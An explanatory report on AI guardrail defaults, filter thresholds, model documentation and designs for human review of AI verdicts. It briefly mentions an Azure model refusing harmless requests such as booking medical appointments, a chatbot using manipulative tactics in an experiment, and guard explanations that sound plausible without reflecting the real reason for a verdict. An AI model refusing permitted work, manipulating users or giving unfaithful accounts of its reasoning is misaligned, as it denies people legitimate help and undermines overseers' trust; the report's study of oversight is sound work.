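### What guardrail vendors preset

Microsoft sets Azure OpenAI's content filter to a medium threshold by default for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, in both prompts and replies. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, the filter then blocks content it rates medium or high and lets through content it rates low.

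Microsoft's examples show what this preset means in practice. A message from someone who has had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's death, and who asks for advice, counts as low severity. The bank's chatbot may receive messages like this from customers in debt. The bank wouldn't want to block them, but it might want an employee to see them. Microsoft lets integrators label content at severity levels that the filter doesn't block, so the bank could let these messages through and still flag them for an employee. But the integrator has to realise that whether to block a message and whether to alert someone are separate decisions.

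Presets differ between products, even within one company. For some other models it hosts, Microsoft sets text filters to medium and image filters to low, so the image filters also block content rated low. TrueFoundry sells a gateway that sits between applications and AI models, and its content moderation flags anything with a severity of 2 or more by default. If its scale matches Microsoft's, where 2 means low, a company that moved from Azure's preset to TrueFoundry's would get a much stricter filter without choosing one.

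Thresholds can also look more precise than they are. WSO2's *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation* describes a gateway to Microsoft's filter and lists thresholds of 4 for hate and violence, 5 for sexual content and 3 for self-harm, on a scale from 0 to 7. But Microsoft lists only four possible ratings: 0, 2, 4 and 6. If the filter returns only those, thresholds of 3 and 4 have the same effect, and a threshold of 5 blocks only content rated 6. An integrator who sees the 3 may wrongly believe that the gateway is more cautious about self-harm than about hate and violence.

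Mozilla.ai's wrapper for OpenAI's service, described in *OpenAI Moderation*, sets its extra threshold to 0.5 by default for every category. Mozilla.ai gives no reason for that number in the wrapper's documentation and has recorded no benchmark results for it.

Claude Code's default setting determines who makes decisions. From August 14, 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. Customers on the Enterprise plan, and those who used Claude through Anthropic's API or another company's cloud, still had to turn auto mode on. Anthropic said this would give administrators time to review the change, and planned to make auto mode the default for these customers within about a month. On October 22, when it announced the same default for most Claude apps on the smaller plans, it promised to email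 Enterprise administrators before switching their organisations.

Large organisations therefore had time to study the change before it applied to them, while individual developers got a notice and could switch back. Anthropic presented the new default alongside tests in which auto mode matched or beat manual approval, so users had reason to take the default as a recommendation. Anthropic also stopped charging people on the individual and team plans for the extra computing the classifier uses. The default may therefore explain only part of any increase in auto mode sessions.

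### Whose costs does the threshold reflect?

A threshold always implies a view of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is *k* times as bad and the scores are well calibrated, the best threshold is 1 / (1 + *k*). Turning this around gives the value of *k* for which a threshold *t* would be right:

*k* = (1 − *t*) / *t*

| Threshold | A miss is this many times as bad as a false alarm |
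|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 99 |

Mozilla.ai's threshold of 0.5 would suit an application where missing a harmful message is no worse than blocking a harmless one, which few banks would say is true of theirs. The wrapper also fails anything that OpenAI flags, but OpenAI's thresholds are unpublished, so the integrator can't work out what trade-off between the two errors they imply.

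An integrator who has tested two settings can do a similar calculation without calibrated scores. Suppose the bank's strict setting produces 1,980 false alarms and 100 misses per 100,000 messages, and its loose setting produces 495 false alarms and 300 misses. The loose setting avoids 1,485 false alarms but adds 200 misses, so it is better only if a miss does less harm than about 7.4 false alarms. If each wrongly blocked question leads to a phone call that costs the bank $2, the loose setting is better when a miss costs less than about $15. The strict setting is therefore slightly better for a chatbot whose misses cost $20 each, and far better for an agent whose misses cost $5,000 each.

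The vendor can't do this calculation for every customer, because it doesn't know their costs. It also has its own costs. Customers who see harmless messages blocked will complain to the vendor or leave, but they may never discover the harmful messages that get through. A vendor that fears a scandal might choose a stricter preset instead. In either case, the vendor didn't choose the preset with this bank's customers in mind.

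A severity threshold filters content by how offensive it is, rather than by the probability that it is offensive. Azure's medium setting allows "I hate you! You are so stupid", Microsoft's example of low-severity hate. That may be fine for a bank but unacceptable for a homework helper used by eight-year-olds.

### How many customers change the settings?

Microsoft, OpenAI and Mozilla.ai don't appear to have published how many of their customers keep the preset thresholds, and no independent study seems to have counted them. Vendors of hosted services could probably count them from their own records.

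The best substitute for direct evidence on AI safety tools comes from other software. *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2015) studied the settings of thousands of customers of a commercial storage system and of hundreds of people who used two open-source server programs. Between 6% and 17% of the available settings had each been set by a majority of users. The paper also examined 620 configuration problems that users had reported. Depending on the system, between 18% and 53% arose because someone had kept a default that didn't suit their circumstances.

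Most people who run such systems are professional administrators, so technical skill doesn't stop people from keeping a default they should change. But all 620 cases were problems, so they can't show how often a default is wrong, and most of the defaults that people left alone were probably fine. The users who reported these problems had also noticed that something was wrong, while the bank may never notice that its threshold lets too many harmful messages through.

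People change defaults that get in their way. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, the share of Claude Code users with a rule to stop permission prompts for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Customers complain when a content filter blocks too much but rarely report what it misses, so integrators may loosen strict presets and leave lenient ones unchanged.

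If a vendor did publish a count of customers using the default setting, medium, it wouldn't distinguish those who tested the filter and found that medium worked best from those who never opened the settings. Comparing the settings of customers with very different needs would be more informative. If nearly all children's games and adult fiction sites used medium, many of them would be using it because it was the default.

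### Code examples and warnings

Documentation is supposed to tell developers when a default doesn't suit them, but experiments suggest that programmers often go to it for working code instead.

Naiakshina and colleagues summarise several of these experiments. Acar and colleagues (2016) gave Android developers four tasks, including storing data and making encrypted connections. Developers who had only the official Android documentation wrote more secure code than those who used Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, but less of their code worked. A programmer with a deadline therefore has a reason to choose Stack Overflow. In a 2017 study of Python encryption tools, Acar and colleagues concluded that developers need accessible documentation with code examples that are both secure and easy to use.

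Programmers copy both secure and insecure examples. All 12 students who stored passwords securely had copied and pasted code to do it. Among the freelancers, Naiakshina and colleagues traced the security code of 16 to examples on the internet. Seven had copied strong methods and nine had copied weak or unsuitable ones. The writer of an example therefore makes a decision for many people who will never read the explanation beside it. This makes it more worrying that most of OpenAI's sample programs for checking replies print only the true-or-false flags.

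Developers can also receive advice while they work. Gorski and colleagues (2018) built security warnings into a programming interface and tested them in an online experiment with 53 GitHub users. Of those who received a warning with advice, 73% improved their insecure code. The result is encouraging, although the task was short and participants had little else to attend to. Pydantic's warning about guardrail functions that return text works on the same principle.

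Software can give such a warning only about a mistake it can detect. It can detect that a function has returned the wrong type of value, but not that a threshold of 0.5 is wrong for a bank. Warnings can also be too frequent. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) points out that continual security prompts may wear developers out, much as constant permission prompts do.

### What model cards leave out

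A downloadable guardrail usually comes with a model card, a document that explains what the model is for, how its developers trained and tested it, and where it is likely to fail. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

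Integrators most need a model card's sections on limitations and evaluation. The study covered models of every kind, and guardrails may have better cards than average because their makers expect customers to ask about safety. An empty section may mean that the makers tested the model but didn't report the results, or that they never tested it.

Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that adding the cards was moderately associated with more downloads. They did not measure whether the people who downloaded the models read about the limitations or tested for them. Better documentation might make developers more careful, but it might only make a model look more trustworthy.

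### Reading OpenAI's developer sheet

The sheet that OpenAI published for its moderation model in June 2026 reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for each category of harm. To draw this curve, a tester moves the threshold across its full range and records recall (the share of harmful messages caught) and precision (the share of flags that are correct) at each step. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that guesses at random scores about the same as the share of harmful messages in the test data.

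An integrator can use these figures to compare OpenAI's model with another one if someone has tested both on the same data. They are much less useful for comparing categories, because OpenAI doesn't report how common each kind of harm was in the test. The model looks far worse at detecting threatening harassment, with an AUPRC of 0.637, than sexual content, with 0.950. But if half the test messages were sexual and only 2% were threats, guessing would score 0.5 for sexual content and 0.02 for threats, and 0.637 would be a large improvement over guessing.

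The figures also don't show how the service performs at the threshold that OpenAI has chosen for its flags. Suppose the test data contained 1,000 threatening messages. A curve with an area of about 0.65 could pass through both of these points:

| Threshold | Threats caught | Threats missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 600 | 100 | 80% |
| Low | 800 | 200 | 1,200 | 40% |

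OpenAI's flag might match either row or neither. A developer who relies on it needs to know whether it misses 20% of threats or 60%, and an AUPRC of 0.637 is compatible with both.

Even the precision at OpenAI's threshold wouldn't apply to the bank, because harmful messages are probably rarer there than in the test. The miss rate and false-alarm rate would be better starting points, although the bank's messages might be harder or easier to judge than OpenAI's.

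The sheet covers only text, so a photo-sharing site that uses the service to check images gets no performance figures. OpenAI also reports that its latest update improved accuracy in forty languages but doesn't give the results for any of them.

Other parts of the sheet are more useful for planning a test. OpenAI warns that the model may still judge content differently depending on which demographic group the content mentions, despite training on artificial sentences to reduce this problem. The bank could check for this by changing only the nationality or religion in harmless customer messages and seeing whether the model's judgment changes. OpenAI also links to a public release of moderation data. In an afternoon, an integrator could run those examples through the service and count the errors at the shipped threshold. This would fill part of the gap, but it would not measure the error rate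 on the bank's own customer messages.

### When "high" means two things

An integrator who decides to change a threshold still has to know which way to move it. *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI* (Kumar, 2025) describes how Kumar, an Azure customer, tried to let more severe content through the filter. The documentation implied that the right setting was "high", while the settings screen implied "low". Kumar spent four hours with Microsoft's support staff, who recommended "high". That setting made the filter block more, and going back to "low" made it more lenient.

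This is a single report from September 2025. Kumar asked for official confirmation that the documentation was out of date, but the thread contains none. Still, the confusion is understandable because both readings are sensible.

| What the word describes | "High" | "Low" |
|---|---|---|
| How severe content must be before the filter blocks it | Lenient | Strict |
| How much the filter blocks | Strict | Lenient |

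Microsoft has used "low" for both strict and lenient settings. In its content moderation for Windows apps, Microsoft describes "low" as a strict setting that allows only content rated 0 or 1. Azure's labels may since have become clearer. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (April 2026) quoted a setting labeled "Lowest blocking" and explained as blocking only high-severity content, which is hard to misread.

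Kumar noticed the problem because the filter was blocking content that it should have allowed. Someone who made the opposite mistake would have a harder time noticing. If the developer of a children's game chose "high" thinking it meant the most protection, when it actually blocked only the most severe content, the game would run smoothly and nobody would complain about blocked messages. One test message of medium severity would reveal the mistake. Microsoft suggests sending a test prompt to confirm that the filter is active, but a high-severity prompt would be blocked at either setting.

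Smaller differences in wording can mislead people too. In its description of the default policies, Microsoft writes that the filter blocks content that "exceeds" the severity threshold. Taken literally, this means that a medium threshold lets medium-severity content through. According to Microsoft's configuration guide, the filter blocks medium-severity content as well, but an integrator might read only one of the two documents.

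Mujtaba, a customer, found that even at the lowest blocking level, the service answered harmless requests, such as one about booking medical appointments, with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." Mujtaba blamed the filter. But according to Microsoft's documentation, a blocked prompt produces an error with the code `content_filter`, so an ordinary sentence of refusal more likely came from the language model itself. If so, no filter setting would have fixed it. Mujtaba either hadn't found this documentation or hadn't connected it to the problem.

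A default can also seem to change without notice. Lee (2026), in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, reported for LG Electronics that prompts Azure had blocked as highly violent were now passing with a low rating, although the company hadn't changed its settings. One prompt asked for the latest news about information technology, so the old rating looks like a false alarm and the new one like an improvement. Lee couldn't tell whether Microsoft had improved the filter, weakened it or made a temporary mistake, and asked for a history of changes. Microsoft's staff closed the case after sharing settings that blocked the prompts, and their public summary doesn't explain the cause. With a dated list of changes to the model and its presets, Lee would have known whether to test again.

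### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act will set minimum standards for documentation and oversight, but only for high-risk AI systems. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, the known circumstances that could make it less accurate, and the measures that help people oversee it. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

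The high-risk category includes AI systems for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. An amendment postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and to August 2, 2028 for the products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The bank's chatbot for questions about card fees isn't high-risk, so the documentation for its guardrail can stay thin. A system that assesses whether a person qualifies for a loan is high-risk. If the bank built one using a guardrail it had bought, the bank would generally be the provider and would have to document the accuracy of the whole system. The bank could then press the guardrail's vendor for error rates. The Act requires component suppliers to agree in writing on the information they will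 provide, although it exempts most free and open-source tools.

Even then, Article 13 doesn't specify which accuracy metrics the instructions must contain. Unless technical standards or regulators require more, a provider could arguably comply by reporting only a summary figure like AUPRC, without the miss rate at the default threshold.

Article 14 covers the people who oversee the system in use, such as a loan officer who sees its recommendations. The integrator who accepted a preset threshold a year earlier may not be one of them. Awareness of automation bias is also a limited remedy, since teaching Skitka's students about it did not help them catch events their aid failed to announce.

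## Which designs keep a human check working?

Teaching people about automation bias has only partly helped, and better displays of uncertainty have sometimes led people to check less. Some designers have therefore tried to change what people do. A tool can send doubtful cases to a person, collect that person's judgement before showing its verdict, or mix in test cases to check whether people are paying attention. Integrators seldom see verdicts, so a tool can require them to make certain decisions before it runs.

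### A third verdict: send to review

Adding a third verdict to a guardrail that can only pass or block messages lets it send doubtful ones to a person instead of guessing. The standard rule for when to do this comes from C.-K. Chow. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, if sending a case to a person is a fifth as bad as making an error, the system should decide by itself only when it is more than 80% sure.

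That version treats both errors as equally bad, which doesn't suit the bank. Suppose a miss costs 20, a wrongful block costs 1 and a review costs 0.5, and the reviewer is always right. If *p* is the chance that a message is harmful, the expected costs are:

| Verdict | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pass | 20*p* |
| Block | 1 − *p* |
| Review | 0.5 |

Suppose passing a harmful message counts as a loss of 20, blocking a harmless one as 1, and reviewing any message as 0.5. If *p* is the chance that a message is harmful, passing it has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when 20*p* < 0.5, so the guardrail should pass messages below 2.5%. Blocking has a lower expected loss than reviewing when 1 − *p* < 0.5, so the guardrail should block messages above 50% and send the rest to review. Without a reviewer, it would have to block everything above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Most of the review range, from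 4.8% to 50%, therefore covers messages that a guardrail without a reviewer would block, usually wrongly.

The review band shrinks if the reviewer makes mistakes. If the reviewer overlooks 20% of harmful messages, a review costs 0.5 + 4*p*, and the band runs from 3.1% to 10%. If the reviewer overlooks more than 47.5%, the band disappears, because passing or blocking a message always costs less than reviewing it. Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, so at these costs, paying people who performed like them to review messages would waste money.

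An overconfident score can also empty the band. Suppose the guardrail's logits, the raw numbers behind its probabilities, are three times too far apart.

| True chance of harm | Score | What the guardrail does | Cheapest verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | Pass | Review |
| 10% | 0.14% | Pass | Review |
| 20% | 1.5% | Pass | Review |
| 30% | 7.3% | Review | Review |
| 60% | 77% | Block | Block |

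Everything with a true risk between 2.5% and about 23% now passes unread. The reviewer's queue gets shorter, which the integrator could easily mistake for an improvement.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But the bank only needs to know whether a message's probability of being harmful is above or below 2.5% and 50%, so it can concentrate its testing on scores near those two thresholds. If it labels 400 messages that score close to 2.5%, about ten should be harmful. If 80 are, the lower threshold is far too lenient.

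Reviewers also have limited time, so a bank can minimise costs while capping the share of messages that go to review. In effect, it raises the cost it assigns to each review until the queue is short enough. Raising that cost from 0.5 to 0.8 narrows the review band to messages with a 4% to 20% chance of harm. If the cost keeps rising, messages with about a 5% chance of harm are the last to drop out, because reviewing them saves the most. Reviewing the messages closest to 50% instead would save almost nothing.

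German breast screening shows how such bands can work in practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. An AI system tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal, marked a small group as highly suspicious and left the rest unlabelled. Radiologists still read every examination. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women for more tests.

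The "normal" tag seems to have made radiologists look less closely. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 seconds on unlabelled ones. That may be sensible, since the tagged images were probably easier and contained only 20 of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group. But hurried readers may have missed other cancers in them. The comparison also wasn't randomised, because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, and Vara, which makes the system, took part in the study.

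The closest equivalent to a review band among developers is a practice Pan and colleagues found in teams building agents, where experts read the outputs that an automated judge had scored with low confidence. Nobody seems to have measured whether a review band makes integrators or their reviewers miss less.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

People may defer less to a tool if they have to think before they see its advice or accept it. Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt a quick judgement in this way. Doctors used them, as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, before designers added them to AI tools.

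Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to click to see the advice, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. These are the results for finding the ingredient to remove:

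| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse in those cases than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed because, judging by the averages, forcing reduced accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right.

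Participants found the forcing designs more complex and gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Forcing also tended to help people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't. If a company chooses between two review screens by asking its staff which they prefer, it could easily pick the one that reduces overreliance less.

The three forcing designs did about equally well, so this experiment can't show whether deciding first matters in particular. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested that directly in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They asked 150 people to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements, either before or after seeing an AI's assessment. The AI was right about two defendants and wrong about the third.

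| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement correct when the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgement correct both times the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Correct when asked to confirm or change the AI's wrong assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

Judging first protected people from the AI's mistake only until they saw it. The difference that remained afterward, 43.2% against 34.2%, could easily be chance. People who judged first also formed their own opinion without the benefit of good advice. At the bank, hiding the verdict would therefore help only if the reviewer's first answer affected how the message was handled, for example if the message went to a second person when that answer and the verdict disagreed.

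The German screening system handled disagreement better. For the most suspicious images, the radiologist read the examination without help, and the AI raised an alert only if the radiologist judged it normal. Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts, in fewer than 1% of examinations, and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of the cancers in the AI group, although a second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. The bank could copy this by having its reviewer label a message without seeing the guardrail's score, then raising an alert only if the reviewer allows a message scored as almost certainly harmful.

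Later experiments suggest that the kind of interruption matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, and asking both questions may have had no benefit or even been harmful. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful than the one about assumptions.

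Requiring a written response in addition to a warning may be unnecessary. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics. A well-timed warning cut the share of the chatbot's recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Adding a required written response had no detectable further benefit, though with participants split into five groups, the experiment could have missed a modest one.

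A pause can help if it comes when people are too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) made people wait ten seconds before deciding whenever their trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10, and they relied on it less and made better decisions. Showing an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds when trust was low did not help.

None of these experiments studied integrators. A proposed version for them would ask integrators to write down, before testing a filter, what miss rate would be too high for launch. An integrator who had written "10%" might find it harder to dismiss a result of 25%.

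### Planted test cases

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, and people who search for rare things tend to miss them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners see threats more often and get feedback on whether they caught them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at many European airports who catch too few of the projected threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

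The evidence better supports using planted cases to measure attention than to improve it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes research by Wolfe and colleagues, who tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* suggests that the bursts lead people to expect more targets, so they become readier to report one. For the bank, this would mean that the reviewer has a lower threshold for reporting a problem. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not raise detection more than having two people screen each image.

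The measurement is less reliable when the planted items are easy to recognize as fakes. Screeners at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied caught 88% of planted threats on average. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot fakes may score well and still miss real weapons. The bank's reviewer could also learn to spot the planted messages if they came from a public collection of jailbreaks and looked nothing like a customer's question.

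Anthropic used the same method in an experiment with paid testers using a coding agent. The experiment shows that planted cases can reveal how many dangerous commands people approve, but not that planting them regularly would make programmers more careful.

A filter doesn't get bored, so planting harmful messages has a different purpose there. It tests everything between the customer and the verdict, including the bank's own code. A nightly program could send 500 known harmful messages through the live system from a marked test account, so that nobody mistakes them for a real customer's. The integrator might then receive a weekly report like this one, with averages per night:

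| | Last week | This week |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 380 | 350 |
| Sent to review | 70 | 62 |
| Passed by the filter | 50 | 50 |
| Passed without a check | 0 | 38 |

The filter is about as accurate as before, but the number of harmful messages that get through has risen from 50 to 88 because some checks never ran. Testing the filter on its own would not have revealed this. A sensible integrator would next look at what the 38 additional messages have in common, such as their length.

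Some of the 500 messages should stay the same from week to week. If the filter always treats the same input the same way, any change in their results means something in the system has changed. The rest should be new, because a fixed set can't test for tricks that fraudsters invent later. The bank should also tell the company that supplies its chatbot's model about the tests, because that company's safety systems could flag them as abuse.

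The reviewer needs a separate test, and a small test is weak evidence. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted messages could still be missing as many as 14% of such messages. It would take several weeks of planted messages to tell a careful reviewer from a fairly careless one.

### Interfaces that make neglect an error

Most interfaces make it easy for integrators to ignore a check that never ran. According to Mozilla.ai's *Taxonomy*, even a tool that normally returns a score may leave it empty when the any-guardrail library can't read the model's answer. Nothing forces the program to handle an empty score.

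A stricter library could return one of five distinct results and have no single true-or-false field:

```python
match guard.check(message, miss=20, block=1, review=0.5):
    case Passed():      send(message)
    case Flagged():     refuse(message)
    case Doubtful():    ask_reviewer(message)
    case NotChecked():  ask_reviewer(message)
    case Failed():      retry_later(message)
```

A type checker, which examines code before it runs, can be set to report an error if the integrator leaves out one of the cases. In some languages, such as Rust, the compiler does this automatically. The integrator could still let unchecked messages through, but would have to write a line of code to do so, which a colleague could see and question.

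The example also has no default threshold. If the integrator leaves out the three costs, the program stops with an error. The library would use these costs to calculate the 2.5% and 50% thresholds, provided its scores were well calibrated. Asking for costs may work better than asking for a threshold, because a bank can estimate what a miss costs but may not know whether 0.3 is a good setting.

Two sets of findings support parts of this design. In the password studies, a hash function with a built-in salt meant that programmers didn't have to remember to add one, a step they often missed. Gorski and colleagues' warnings led most programmers who saw them to improve insecure code. A good interface can therefore prevent mistakes, but it is less clear whether it can make programmers think about a decision. Java, for example, requires programmers to handle certain errors, but they can meet this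 requirement with an empty block of code.

Integrators could likewise copy `miss=20` from an example without considering how much harm a miss would do them. A library could go further and refuse to run in production until the integrator supplied test results on at least 100 harmful messages. Integrators would be less likely to meet that requirement without thinking, though they could quite easily make up the results. No one appears to have tried any of these proposals on integrators, whether the five-way result, the required error weights or the required test.

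### Do explanations help?

Designers can also have a guardrail explain its verdict, hoping that a person will notice when the reasoning is wrong. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants still followed wrong advice 64% of the time when nothing forced them to stop and think. All of the advice came with an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanations helped or hurt.

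Other experiments found that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. On harder tasks, people who saw explanations used them and relied less on wrong answers than people who saw only a prediction. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand. It fell when people could earn a bonus for correct answers, which suggests that overreliance is partly a choice.

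*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest, on two tasks where people could check the AI's suggestion for themselves. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more, so making people fill in the gaps seems to have been a disadvantage.

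However, the review *Who Does What?* cites Steyvers and colleagues, who found that explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers. A layperson may be unable to verify anything in an explanation of a medical answer, so the explanation may do little more than sound competent.

The wording of a verdict matters too. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested 438 clinicians and 516 other people on calls to a fictitious crisis line. A biased AI swayed their decisions when it recommended what to do, but not when it only flagged a risk. A guardrail that shows the bank's reviewer "mentions forged payslips" might therefore work better than one that shows "block this customer".

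Several recent guard models write explanations. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reaches its verdict without writing out its reasoning. A second, smaller model writes an explanation only when an auditor asks for it, which adds about a quarter of a second. Another language model judged up to 87.7% of these explanations acceptable, and people agreed with 95% of its judgements in a sample of 386.

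An acceptable explanation may not be the real reason for the guard's verdict. When the researchers trained an explainer that saw only the conversation, not the guard's internal reasoning, the judge still accepted 83.8% of its explanations. Most of the apparent quality therefore comes from writing something plausible about the conversation. The researchers warn that fluent explanations can support wrong decisions, and give an example. They did not test whether the explanations help a reviewer catch the guard's mistakes.

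An explanation helps the bank's reviewer if it is faster to check than the message itself. An explanation that points to the words "credit card details" and the rule they supposedly break lets the reviewer see at once that the customer was only reporting a lost card. A paragraph about the general dangers of financial fraud would take longer to read and give the reviewer nothing to check.

### Does friction make developers switch the tool off?

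All of these designs except explanations deliberately add work, which people may avoid. Claude Code users, for example, started a quarter of interactive sessions with every permission prompt turned off.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found similar behaviour among developers who use AI to review code. About 11% had scaled back the automated reviewer because it was imprecise or presented its comments badly. One had let it run by itself until colleagues complained that "this thing is way too verbose". But 46% were often worried that overreliance on AI would make reviews shallower. The developers offered helpful strategies for every other severe problem they reported, but none for overreliance.

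Those developers were reacting mostly to poor comments, not to a deliberate pause or question. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) offers better evidence about friction itself. In that study, people wrote answers with an AI's help. Some had to draft their own answer before seeing the AI's, and found this too much effort. When the requirement was lifted, they relied on the AI more, perhaps to make up for the earlier work. Similarly, if the bank made its reviewer write a reason for every decision and then dropped the requirement, the reviewer's later decisions might be less careful.

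People can also comply without thinking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a forced question may teach experienced reviewers to type meaningless text, even if it improves the average result in an experiment. The paper recommends adding friction only where people actually overrely on the tool. It gives no measurements from code review to support this, but the German screening alerts, which appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations, are a good example of selective friction.

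The objection applies much less to an integrator's set-up work. A programmer writes the code to handle a "not checked" result once, perhaps in ten minutes, while a programmer who answers permission prompts may face hundreds. A nightly test needs no attention until something goes wrong. The designs that interrupt people least also target the integrator's main risk, which is failing to notice misses.

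An annoying design can still be worthwhile if enough people keep using it. Suppose a forced pause raises the share of harmful messages that reviewers catch from 60% to 80%, but leads some companies to drop human review altogether. The pause does more good than harm if fewer than a quarter of companies drop review. Experiments have measured how much such designs improve decisions, and surveys have recorded developers turning tools down or off, but no study seems to have measured both in the same group of developers.
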